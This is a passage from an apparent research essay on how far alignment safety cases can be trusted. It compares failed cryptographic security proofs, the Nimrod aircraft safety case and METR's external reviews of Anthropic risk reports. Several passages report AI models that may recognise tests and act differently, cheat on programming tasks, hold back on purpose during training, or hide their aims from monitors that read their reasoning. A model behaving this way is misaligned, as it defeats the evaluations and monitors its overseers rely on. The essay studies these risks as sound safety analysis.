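The claim about files is the most promising one to prove, because the program that grants access is ordinary code with an exact meaning. A proof about that program also wouldn't depend on whether the AI assistant recognises tests. However, it would cover only what the company had described formally, and the assistant might get the same data another way, such as through a colleague with wider access.

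Safety cases contain a lot of ordinary prose, and the closest evidence on translating such prose into logic comes from law. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tested a method that translates legal rules into logic and back into English, then uses a program to check whether the formal versions agree. The meaning had drifted about twice as often when the versions still disagreed after repairs as when they agreed. Agreement is therefore useful evidence of a good translation, but some rules had drifted even though their formal versions matched.

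The assurance that machine checking would add depends on how many alignment arguments fail only because of bad reasoning. Suppose that 20% of arguments have a serious flaw, that Lean catches every reasoning flaw and no other kind, and that the company drops the arguments that fail the check.

| Share of flawed arguments with only reasoning errors | Chance of a serious flaw after a perfect formal check |
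|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

Pure mathematics is probably close to the top row, if someone has checked the statement. The bottom row looks more realistic for the office assistant, because the inferences are short and most of the doubt is about the premises.

Formalisation could still help the people who judge those premises. In a prose argument, readers can miss an assumption buried in a definition or behind the word "clearly", as they missed the absent condition in Roos's theorem for 41 years. The kernel accepts a proof only if every assumption it uses is in the formal statement or on the list of axioms. A formal version of the office assistant's argument would have to include the hypothesis that the assistant behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Lean could not check whether that is true, but reviewers would find it on the list of things they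 had to approve. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that hurried formalisation is likely to do lasting damage. For a safety case, the danger would be thousands of machine-written definitions and hypotheses that no reviewer has time to read.

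## Approved security proofs that failed

Cryptographers have long worked with the kind of theorem alignment researchers would like to have. Since the late 1990s, they have usually published new encryption and signature schemes with a mathematical proof of security, and standards bodies have approved some of these schemes for use in real products. Attackers then have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, which they wouldn't have with a theorem in pure mathematics.

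Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a *security proof* into four parts:

- an exact description of the scheme
- a definition of the attacker, including its goal, what it may observe or request, and how much computing power it has
- an assumption, for example that nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time
- a *reduction*, which is a method for turning any successful attack into a solution of the supposedly hard problem

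If a security proof's reduction is correct and the underlying problem is hard, no attacker who fits the proof's definition can break the scheme. The proof doesn't cover attackers who do something the definition leaves out, and it gives no evidence that the problem is hard. Nayebi's off-switch theorem is similarly conditional, since it applies only to an assistant that maximises a known sum of scores.

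### OCB2: a component used against its rules

A block cipher such as AES uses a secret key to scramble a short, fixed-length block of data. OCB2 was a method for applying a block cipher to longer messages so that outsiders couldn't read them and the recipient would notice any tampering. Phillip Rogaway presented it in 2004 at Asiacrypt, a major cryptography conference, with a proof that it was secure as long as the block cipher was. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) reports that researchers had studied it extensively and widely believed it secure because of its proofs.

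Inoue and Minematsu then showed that an attacker who had seen a single encrypted message could forge another that the recipient would accept. OCB2 relies on a component called XEX, which is secure only if the scheme using it follows certain technical rules. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) explains that OCB2 does not always follow them. As with Kempe's two colour swaps, the error was in how sound parts were combined. The theorem about XEX was correct, but it did not apply to the way OCB2 used XEX.

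According to the first report, outsiders still could not read OCB2 messages. About two weeks later, Iwata's *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (2018) showed that they could. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, but once experts had a reason to doubt the proof, they broke what was left of the scheme's security within weeks. Koblitz and Menezes warn that a claimed proof can discourage people from studying a scheme further, since it is supposedly already secure. If that happened here, some of those 14 years without an attack resulted from the proof and shouldn't count as separate evidence for it.

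ISO began to remove OCB2 from its standards. Inoue and colleagues proposed repairs that they could prove secure. Their attacks did not work on the related schemes OCB1 and OCB3. Bernstein (2018) noted that Rogaway had recommended OCB3 for years, but still called the OCB2 story "terrifying".

### XCB: four proofs that failed

XCB is a method for encrypting data on disks without making it longer. David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer proposed it in 2004 without a security proof and added one when they revised it in 2007. According to their theorem, an attacker could not tell XCB from a random scrambling, even if the attacker could get data of their choice encrypted and decrypted. The engineering association IEEE made the 2007 version a standard in 2010.

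The approved text of XCB did not work as printed. Chakraborty, Hernandez-Jimenez and Sarkar (2013) pointed out in *Another Look at XCB* that decryption did not undo encryption and that each step made the message two bits longer. The cause was probably a typo, 127 instead of 129, which anyone would have noticed by following the printed instructions for a single message. They also broke XCB for messages that don't divide evenly into blocks, then wrote new proofs for the 2004 version and for the standard version limited to whole blocks.

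In *Breaking, Repairing and Enhancing XCBv2 into the Tweakable Enciphering Mode GEM*, Bhati, Verbauwhede and Andreeva broke the whole-block version too, and XCB's designers confirmed the attack in September 2024. XCB uses two hash functions, which compress data into a short value using the same secret key. Each function should almost never give the same value for two different inputs. Both existing proofs relied on the false assumption that the sum of the two functions would also have this property.

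A toy example shows how using the same key in two functions can make different inputs give the same sum. Suppose each function multiplies its input by a secret number K. The sum for the inputs 1 and 4 is K + 4K = 5K, and the sum for 2 and 3 is also 5K, whatever K is. With separate keys K and L, the sums would be K + 4L and 2K + 3L, which are equal only if K equals L.

The 2013 group looked for errors in the 2007 proof and found some, but they missed this one and repeated it in their own proof. Using separate keys did not make XCB secure either. In *How to Recover the Full Plaintext of XCB*, Wang, Mao and colleagues showed that on one-block messages every version behaves like an older construction with a known weakness, and they broke all of them.

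| Version | Who proved it secure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| XCBv1 (2004) | Chakraborty and colleagues | Wang and colleagues broke it |
| XCBv2 (2007), the IEEE standard | McGrew and Fluhrer | Chakraborty and colleagues broke it for uneven messages |
| XCBv2, whole blocks only | Chakraborty and colleagues | Bhati and colleagues broke it |
| XCBv3, a repair | Bhati and colleagues | Wang and colleagues broke it |
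| XCB*, another repair | Wang and colleagues | Bhati and colleagues' attack does not work on it |

XCB* adds only two small operations to the design, and its proof may well be correct. But four proofs about nearly the same scheme had already failed, including one by people who had just broken the scheme, so the fifth should be considered more likely to be wrong than an ordinary security proof. A safety case that a company has repaired several times after reviewers found serious flaws should likewise be considered more likely to be wrong than an ordinary safety case.

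### How often the scheme falls with the proof

Koblitz and Menezes list ten major security claims with faulty proofs. Going by the dates they give, the median gap between a proof and the paper explaining its error is about seven years, not much shorter than in the pure mathematics cases. Most of the ten proofs first appeared at Crypto and Eurocrypt, the field's most prestigious conferences. Reviewers there work to strict deadlines, and authors usually put the proofs in an appendix that reviewers are not expected to read, so acceptance may be almost no evidence that a proof is right.

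An error can turn out to be harmless, or it can mean that the scheme is broken. The survey gives some idea of the split, because it describes what became of ten proofs in which Mridul Nandi and his coauthors found mistakes:

| Outcome | Proofs |
|---|---|
| Someone proved the original claim correctly | 4 |
| Someone proved a weaker claim or needed a stronger assumption | 2 |
| New attacks showed that the claimed level of security was wrong | 2 |
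| The scheme was completely insecure | 2 |

So the claim was false in four of the ten cases, almost exactly the share in Bergman's flawed mathematics papers. The match is partly luck, since ten cases chosen by one group looking for flaws can't establish a rate. It still suggests that cryptographers' intuitions about which schemes are secure are no more reliable than mathematicians' intuitions about theorems.

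### Correct proofs of too little

A perfect check of the reasoning would have stopped the proofs above, but it would not have helped with TLS, the protocol that protects connections between browsers and websites. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined encryption with a check for tampering was secure, and he assured readers that current implementations "are safe". His mathematics was correct, but he had left out padding, the filler that real software adds so that a message fits the block length. In 2003 other researchers recovered parts of messages by observing whether a server had rejected an altered message because of its padding or because of the tampering check.

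Engineers changed TLS in 2006 to hide why a message had been rejected. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved the new version secure, provided that a rejection did not reveal its cause, and warned that the proof might not apply otherwise. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson showed that tiny differences in timing still revealed the cause. Their attack did not contradict the proof, because the proof's condition had not been met. The 2018 version of TLS dropped the type of encryption they had attacked.

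Bluetooth had a similar problem. When two devices connect, each displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates. In Lindell's proof, each point is a single object and the six digits are calculated from all of it, but real devices used only one coordinate. An attacker could therefore change the other coordinate without changing the digits, and in 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann used this against all Bluetooth implementations.

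A referee could have checked every line of Lindell's proof without finding the problem, because seeing it required comparing the proof with the Bluetooth specification. In the terms used for alignment arguments, this was a premise gap, and a proof assistant wouldn't have closed it. Researchers had both an automated analysis and handwritten proofs for one option in the 2018 version of TLS, but in 2019 Drucker and Gueron found an attack that makes a user's software misidentify the party it is communicating with.

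A theorem can also describe the real scheme correctly and still guarantee too little to be useful. The reduction may turn a fast attack into a very slow solution of the hard problem, so the attack could exist even if the problem is hard. Koblitz and Menezes call this difference in speed a *tightness gap*. The designers of a signature scheme called MQDSS chose parameter sizes meant to force an attacker to perform 2¹²⁸ operations. A 2019 attack needed only 2⁹⁵, about eight billion times fewer. The attack was consistent with their proof, which did not establish security for any particular size.

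Nayebi's limit on failures by imperfectly trained assistants is a constant times the remaining error, so it could be useless in the same way. If the constant were 10,000, an error of 0.01% would give a limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing.

### HAWK and the question nobody had answered

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for signatures that would resist quantum computers. Its security depends on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve.

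In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that broke the problem on which HAWK's designers had based its security, and the designers changed the problem's definition to account for it. In their 2025 paper *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles expressed confidence in the new definition. They also proved that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of the lattice could halve HAWK's security level in bits. Nobody knew such a symmetry, so they concluded that HAWK was unaffected. In May 2026 NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round.

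Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found such a symmetry after about 60 hours of work that cost roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had by then survived two rounds of expert review over two years, and that the person supervising the model was not a lattice specialist. Anthropic describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, because keys would have to be twice as large to give the same protection. Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that, for the smaller of the two proposed key sizes, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ steps. This is a reduction by a factor of about four trillion, but 2¹⁰⁸ steps is still far too many for any computer.

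HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), they said the obvious repairs, such as doubling the sizes, would make HAWK uncompetitive. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack did no harm.

The attack worked because the problem behind HAWK was easier than people had thought, not because of a mistake in the scheme's security proof. Reviewers had published the question whose answer would weaken HAWK, and it was still open when NIST advanced the scheme a year later. A panel that approves a safety case should therefore list the questions it couldn't answer and record how hard anyone has tried to answer them. The lack of a known way for the assistant to evade monitoring is much weaker evidence of safety if nobody has spent 60 hours looking for one.

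In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately turned up weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods now used to secure internet traffic. These come from the mathematics behind the methods, so they were there long before the models found them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether a security proof was wrong, the security model was incomplete, or an underlying problem was easier than expected.

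### What the proofs are still good for

Koblitz and Menezes think proofs are useful in cryptography. Writing one forces designers to be precise, and a step that can't be proved can point to a real weakness in the scheme. A correct proof also rules out whole classes of attack, so testers can concentrate on the assumptions and on whatever the model leaves out. But Koblitz and Menezes object to the word "proof" in assurances to the public and would prefer "argument". Their survey cites dozens of failures but doesn't count the proofs that held up, so it can't show that most security proofs are wrong.

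Cryptographers also do not rely on referees alone. In December, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, by NIST's Yi-Kai Liu (2025), encouraged researchers to attack the candidates and look for errors in their specifications and proofs. Inviting attacks is a stronger test than refereeing because anyone can take part and a successful attack is easy to confirm. Anthropic's code recovered working keys for a small practice version of HAWK, so nobody had to trust the model's reasoning. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, an earlier NIST candidate. Both failed before anyone depended on them, which is the purpose of the competition.

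But inviting anyone to attack a scheme only helps if capable people try. OCB2's design was public for 14 years before it was broken. Koblitz and Menezes explain why researchers may not bother to attack a problem that exists only to support one scheme's proof. If they solve it, the designers can switch to a slightly different problem and publish a new proof, which wastes the researchers' work.

### Do alignment arguments face a comparable test?

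At present, alignment arguments mostly don't face the outside attacks that signature schemes do. Anyone with a computer can try to break a signature scheme from its published description, but attacking the argument for the office assistant requires the model, the training records and the list of tests, which the company controls. OpenAI's plan to have a team member write a dissent is an improvement, but one colleague is a poor substitute for every cryptographer who would like to be known for breaking a standard. And if a critic shows that the assistant recognises the 1,000 test questions, the company may respond in the way Koblitz and Menezes describe, with new questions and a slightly different argument.

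A break is also harder to define. A forged signature either passes the check or fails it, but if the assistant leaves out an awkward fact, the company and its critics can disagree about whether that was dishonest.

The main difference between a cipher and a model is that a cipher gives the same output for the same key and input whether a researcher or a criminal is using it, so failed attacks by researchers are evidence about what criminals could do. A model that can detect tests could behave differently during them, so failed attacks on it would be much weaker evidence.

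The company could come closest to the cryptographers' test with its claim that the assistant can't open files outside its own folder. It could publish the program that grants access and pay anyone who gets the assistant to open a forbidden file. It wouldn't need a panel to judge whether an attack had succeeded, and the program would work the same way for everyone, as a cipher does.

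## What independent approval of safety cases has been worth

Engineers write a safety case for an airliner or a reactor because they can't test either one by inviting strangers to make it fail, as cryptographers do with a cipher. Somebody outside the design team usually has to accept the safety case. Like an alignment argument, it makes claims about a real system that nobody can confirm by reading alone.

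### Who writes a safety case and who approves it

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "the office assistant will not cause serious harm in ordinary office work". It supports this with sub-claims, for example that the assistant rarely lies and can't open files outside its own folder. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as 1,000 test answers or the code that grants file access. The case also lists its assumptions, such as that only trained staff will use the assistant.

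Buhl and colleagues draw their debate-based safety case as a diagram with two further elements. A *side-claim* explains why the sub-claims are enough to support the claim above them. A *defeater* is a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence. "The assistant recognises tests" is a defeater for the evidence from the 1,000 answers, so the company would have to explain how it had addressed this or why it doesn't matter.

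Who approves a safety case depends on the industry. In British nuclear power, the operator writes the safety case, its own independent staff review it, and the national regulator then decides whether work may go ahead. British train companies once needed approval from Railtrack, the company that owned the tracks, but government inspectors took over after a crash at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people in 1999. Civil aviation regulators rely more on detailed standards that specify which evidence a manufacturer must produce. For military equipment, guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence separates review by a project's safety panel from approval inside the project and approval outside it.

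### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had an approved safety case. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the loss of the aircraft and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

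The danger had built up over 20 years. The manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct near a fuel tank in about 1969. Its successor added a second duct in about 1979 and permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Fuel that overflowed during refuelling could then reach the hot pipes. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) gives their temperature as 400 degrees.

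Rules introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, which had absorbed the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work on the Nimrod's. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the inquiry's executive summary, which blames all three:

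- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air ducts, was both. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
- QinetiQ sent somebody poorly briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
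- The Ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. It later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

QinetiQ signed off without reading what it was approving, so its approval should not have changed anyone's confidence in the safety case. The Ministry's acceptance was little better as evidence. Outsiders would have seen that three organisations backed the safety case, but none of them had properly assessed the fatal hazard.

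H73 was easier to find than the subtle flaw in Kempe's proof. It was on BAE Systems' own list of hazards, and a reviewer could have found it by asking which items were still open. The Nimrod example therefore shows how little an approval is worth when nobody checks the safety case, but not how many flaws a diligent reviewer would have caught.

### Why nobody looked

The inquiry's main explanation was that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but much of it predated the 1989 refuelling equipment. The RAF also used its Nimrods more heavily from the late 1990s, when they were already old. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which the inquiry thought should have been a "wake up call". A company whose office assistant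 has a good record could make the same mistake by relying on that record after retraining the assistant or giving it new tools.

Constant reorganisation and a drive to cut costs by 20% in five years also drew attention away from safety in the part of the Ministry that supported the aircraft. Haddon-Cave adds that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The safety case was handed over during "a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

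Experts had already described most of these weaknesses. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash, a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. That inquiry reported in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began, so knowing how such reviews go wrong evidently wasn't enough. An essay in the London Review of Books describes the same pattern at a butcher's shop that caused a food poisoning outbreak. The shop's food-safety plan gave physically impossible cooling times for meat and left out the handling of bought-in products, which was the source of the outbreak. Inspectors missed both problems.

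Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the military to write them itself, with a major role for front-line staff, and to rename them "Risk Cases" so that writers would look for dangers rather than assume safety. In December 2009 he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. For an AI company, writing the case in-house would involve the people who know the model best, but those people also have the most to gain from its release. Someone else would still have to challenge their assumptions, and the safety engineer Tim Kelly, whom Haddon-Cave cites, thought the skill to do this was too often missing.

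### Fallacies, and numbers for confidence

A disaster inquiry starts from a case that failed, so it can't show how common bad safety arguments are. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight instead examined three industrial safety cases and found a "significant" number of logical fallacies. Three documents are too few to give a base rate, and a fallacy in the argument doesn't mean that the system is dangerous. Still, these arguments were for real industrial systems, and a reader could find the errors without any engineering tests.

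One response is to put a number on how much confidence a safety case deserves. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined the methods proposed for this. They knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually showed one worked example with a plausible answer, rather than running experiments or checking old safety cases. Graydon and Holloway also constructed counterexamples.

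Averaging confidence across hazards can hide a serious one. Suppose reviewers are 99% sure that each of 99 hazards is controlled but only 10% sure about the hundredth. The average is 98%, although the hundredth hazard will probably cause an accident if the conditions for it ever arise. An approver who saw only the average would have no reason to ask about that hazard.

If a safety case needs all of its sub-claims to be true, the chance that at least one is false is no lower than the chance that the weakest one is false, and no higher than the sum of the chances that each is false. These limits from probability theory hold whether or not the sub-claims are independent. They show what a case with several parts requires, but somebody still has to estimate the chance that each part is false.

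### Approving the debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a good example because they say where its support is missing. Its four claims are that training brought both debaters close to their best possible play, that debaters this good are nearly always correct, that continued training keeps them that way, and that a few errors can't do unacceptable harm where the research agent works.

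The claim that the debaters are close to their best play assumes that a model would fall short mainly by avoiding certain strategies, a premise Buhl and colleagues call mostly a hunch. If a model never tries a winning strategy, training can't reward that strategy. Scores might then stop improving, and the developers might mistake a model that was holding back for one at its best. The claim that such debaters are nearly always correct still lacks its mathematical proof. It also requires human judgments without systematic errors, since the best play in a badly judged debate could be to persuade the judge of something false. The claim about continued training inherits both problems because it relies on the same method.

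The claim about harm concerns the setting rather than the model, so reviewers could check much of it directly. They could find out which files and machines the agent can use and how much harm a wrong answer would do. But the argument works only for jobs in which no single error can be disastrous.

Suppose reviewers gave each of the four claims a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong would be between 5% and 20%, or about 19% if the claims are independent. To guarantee a total of no more than 1% without knowing how the errors are related, they would need to reduce the chance for each claim to about 0.25%. Reviewers could not honestly claim that much confidence based on intuition alone. Writing the sketch did help Buhl and colleagues find research problems that went into the agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute.

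Feakins and colleagues object to arguing for safety only once a system is finished. The Nimrod's history supports this objection, since its safety case came more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service. Haddon-Cave agreed with two safety engineers at the University of York that it was counterproductive to "reverse engineer" a safety case that should have existed from the start. If a company starts looking for defeaters only after training its model, fixing a serious one may mean retraining the model, and the company will be tempted to argue the problem away.

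### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Since 2025, outside reviewers have examined real arguments of this kind. The most detailed published reviews come from METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models. It has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that these models were unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR read the full report, including passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also read Anthropic's internal review of the report and saw sample test data.

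METR then sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in ways that would make its written reasoning look more innocent than it was. This mattered because Anthropic's monitors read that reasoning to catch bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted the first answer, both would have relied on a doubtful premise.

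METR's main objection was that a model might be able to pursue a bad aim without writing anything down. A habit learned in training could work like an instinct, and the monitors would find nothing suspicious. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited, and agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues. The published version listed 12, a few of them new, and Anthropic had dealt with many of those it dropped.

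METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) went further on the newer Claude Opus 4.6. It marked METR's view as "Uncertain" on one of Anthropic's four key claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Opus 4.6 might recognise the tests, and METR knew of some misbehaviour the tests had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, for example, METR caught the model cheating in more than 10% of runs. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

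### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three thought this likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

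METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who saw a 40% chance would have counted as evidence of safety. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the expected answer. According to the original version of the review (METR, 2026), Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR's March review had stated that all five employees changed their minds, but one of them had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR caught this mistake only when it examined the survey again.

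METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion that the risk is very low. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had. A summary that mentioned only METR's agreement would be accurate, but it would omit that METR found the company's argument inadequate.

In both 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6, some of METR's confidence came from what had happened after the model's public release. Reviewers deciding whether to approve a release would not have that evidence, and it may never exist for a model that a company keeps for its own use.

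### How much reviewers can see

By the autumn of 2026, METR's access varied widely between reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" because they had only the company's internal report to go on. Two weeks later, METR published two documents based on much greater access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

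| METR's review | Evidence beyond the public report | Main dispute | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, checklist answers, one staff interview | Bad aims might never appear in written reasoning | Risk is low |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6, sabotage | Full report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | The model may recognise tests, and little evidence limits its abilities | Risk is very low but not negligible |
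| May 2026, Opus 4.6, automated research | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | The report's evidence does not establish its conclusion | Risk is very low, based partly on other evidence |
| November 2026, models of 15 July | Private report and extensive internal data | The models may have crossed the early warning threshold | Risk was low |

Other companies have also given METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

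METR has also said what it could not vouch for. In 2025 it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. In May 2026 it did not investigate in depth whether automated AI research would come before dangerous automation in biology or computer security, because it lacked the expertise. A group called MCNAIR addressed some of those topics in a review of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments.

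### Is this kind of review worth having?

The best evidence in favour of METR's review is the changes it led to. Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure and revised its reports after METR's objections. METR also got Anthropic to confirm or deny assumptions that a reader might never have thought to question. QinetiQ, by contrast, asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings.

The weakest point of independent approval is that reviewers depend on the developer for most of their facts. QinetiQ should have read the reports, but BAE Systems had also concealed how much work was unfinished. METR tried to guard against this by privately interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but it had interviewed only one person by the time it published the review. If one relevant employee in five knew that an answer was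 misleading and would say so, one interview would have a 20% chance of exposing the problem, and ten would have an 89% chance.

The developer has also had power over what reviewers publish. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews in March, May and October 2026. METR reported few changes. It reworded one minor issue in March, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in October. But a reviewer who hopes to be given access again might soften a criticism before the company sees it, and a record of redactions would not show that. The terms published in November mention only a right to redact, along with METR's right to disclose whether Anthropic had used it. This is an improvement, but readers still have to rely on METR's account of what most of the key evidence showed.

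No one has to request an outside review. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, had the power to request one for the August report and had not done so. A developer that can choose whether to have a review, and who does it, could avoid reviewers likely to object. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and it kept working with METR after METR called its evidence inadequate.

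Time also limits how much assurance a review can give. METR sent Anthropic its first draft on Opus 4.6 after two weeks, which is longer than most journal referees spend but not long for a safety case covering eight separate routes to disaster. METR's more thorough November review came out almost four months after the date of the models it assessed, too late to affect any decision about their initial use.

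Nobody can yet say how often METR's verdicts are right. The four in the table all accept that the risk was low, and none of those models has caused a catastrophe. But if METR had overlooked a separate 1% chance of catastrophe each time, far more than "very low" suggests, there would still have been a 96% chance that all four verdicts looked right. Reviewers could build a useful record much faster by predicting smaller things. METR has already asked Anthropic for claims that tests could prove wrong, such as which long tasks a model can't complete. For the office assistant, reviewers could write down the chance that users will catch it in a kind of lie that the safety case rules out, then check six months later whether users had done so.

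## Whether experts can judge alignment arguments written by AI

A company's own AI model may soon write much of the safety case that outside reviewers read. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading plan for automating alignment research. Each generation of models would do alignment research on the next, and people would use the results to estimate the chance that the next model secretly pursues aims of its own. The models would take over more of the work as they improved. The plan can succeed only if people can recognise bad arguments even where they could not have written good ones.

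### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, thinks people can judge alignment arguments written by AI. His post *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposes building a system that helps researchers find better alignment methods, rather than solving the whole problem at once. His *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) then defended a plan that combines training on human feedback, AI help for human judges, and automated alignment research.

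The plan relies on evaluation being easier than generation. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in it, but if a second model points out a suspected bug, a person can much more easily tell whether it is real.

Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, argues from everyday experience that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and that investigators often uncover a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Reviewers also don't have to settle every hard case, because they can send back an argument that is too unclear to judge and ask for a clearer one.

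The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the principle holds only for problems whose answers are easy to check. As a counterexample, he notes that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. A checker has to handle whatever it receives, which is hardest when the author is trying to hide a flaw. Wentworth thinks reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error meant death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either.

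In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to this question. If he believed that checking was generally easy, he would also believe that people can delegate work to AI, and his views would mostly match Christiano's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and claims that people cannot tell good alignment proposals from bad ones.

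Even if Leike's principle is true and reviewing a proposal is easier than writing it, reviewers could still accept too many bad proposals. Rejecting some good proposals does little harm, because a model can easily write more, but reviewers must almost never accept a bad one. The medical referees who reviewed papers with planted errors did far less work than it took to write the papers, and they missed about 70% of the major errors.

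An experiment with AI checkers supports Leike on part of the task. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could judge research-level proofs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging one suspected error at a time. Their system OSVerify, which caught the error in the Manin constant proof, has a two-step design for this reason. With a limit of 5% on wrongly rejected proofs, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid ones, compared with 36% when the model voted many times on the whole proof.

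The study used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond the checker's own ability, and 42% of the invalid proofs still passed. Confirming an error is easier than finding it, but a checker can't confirm an error until someone has found it.

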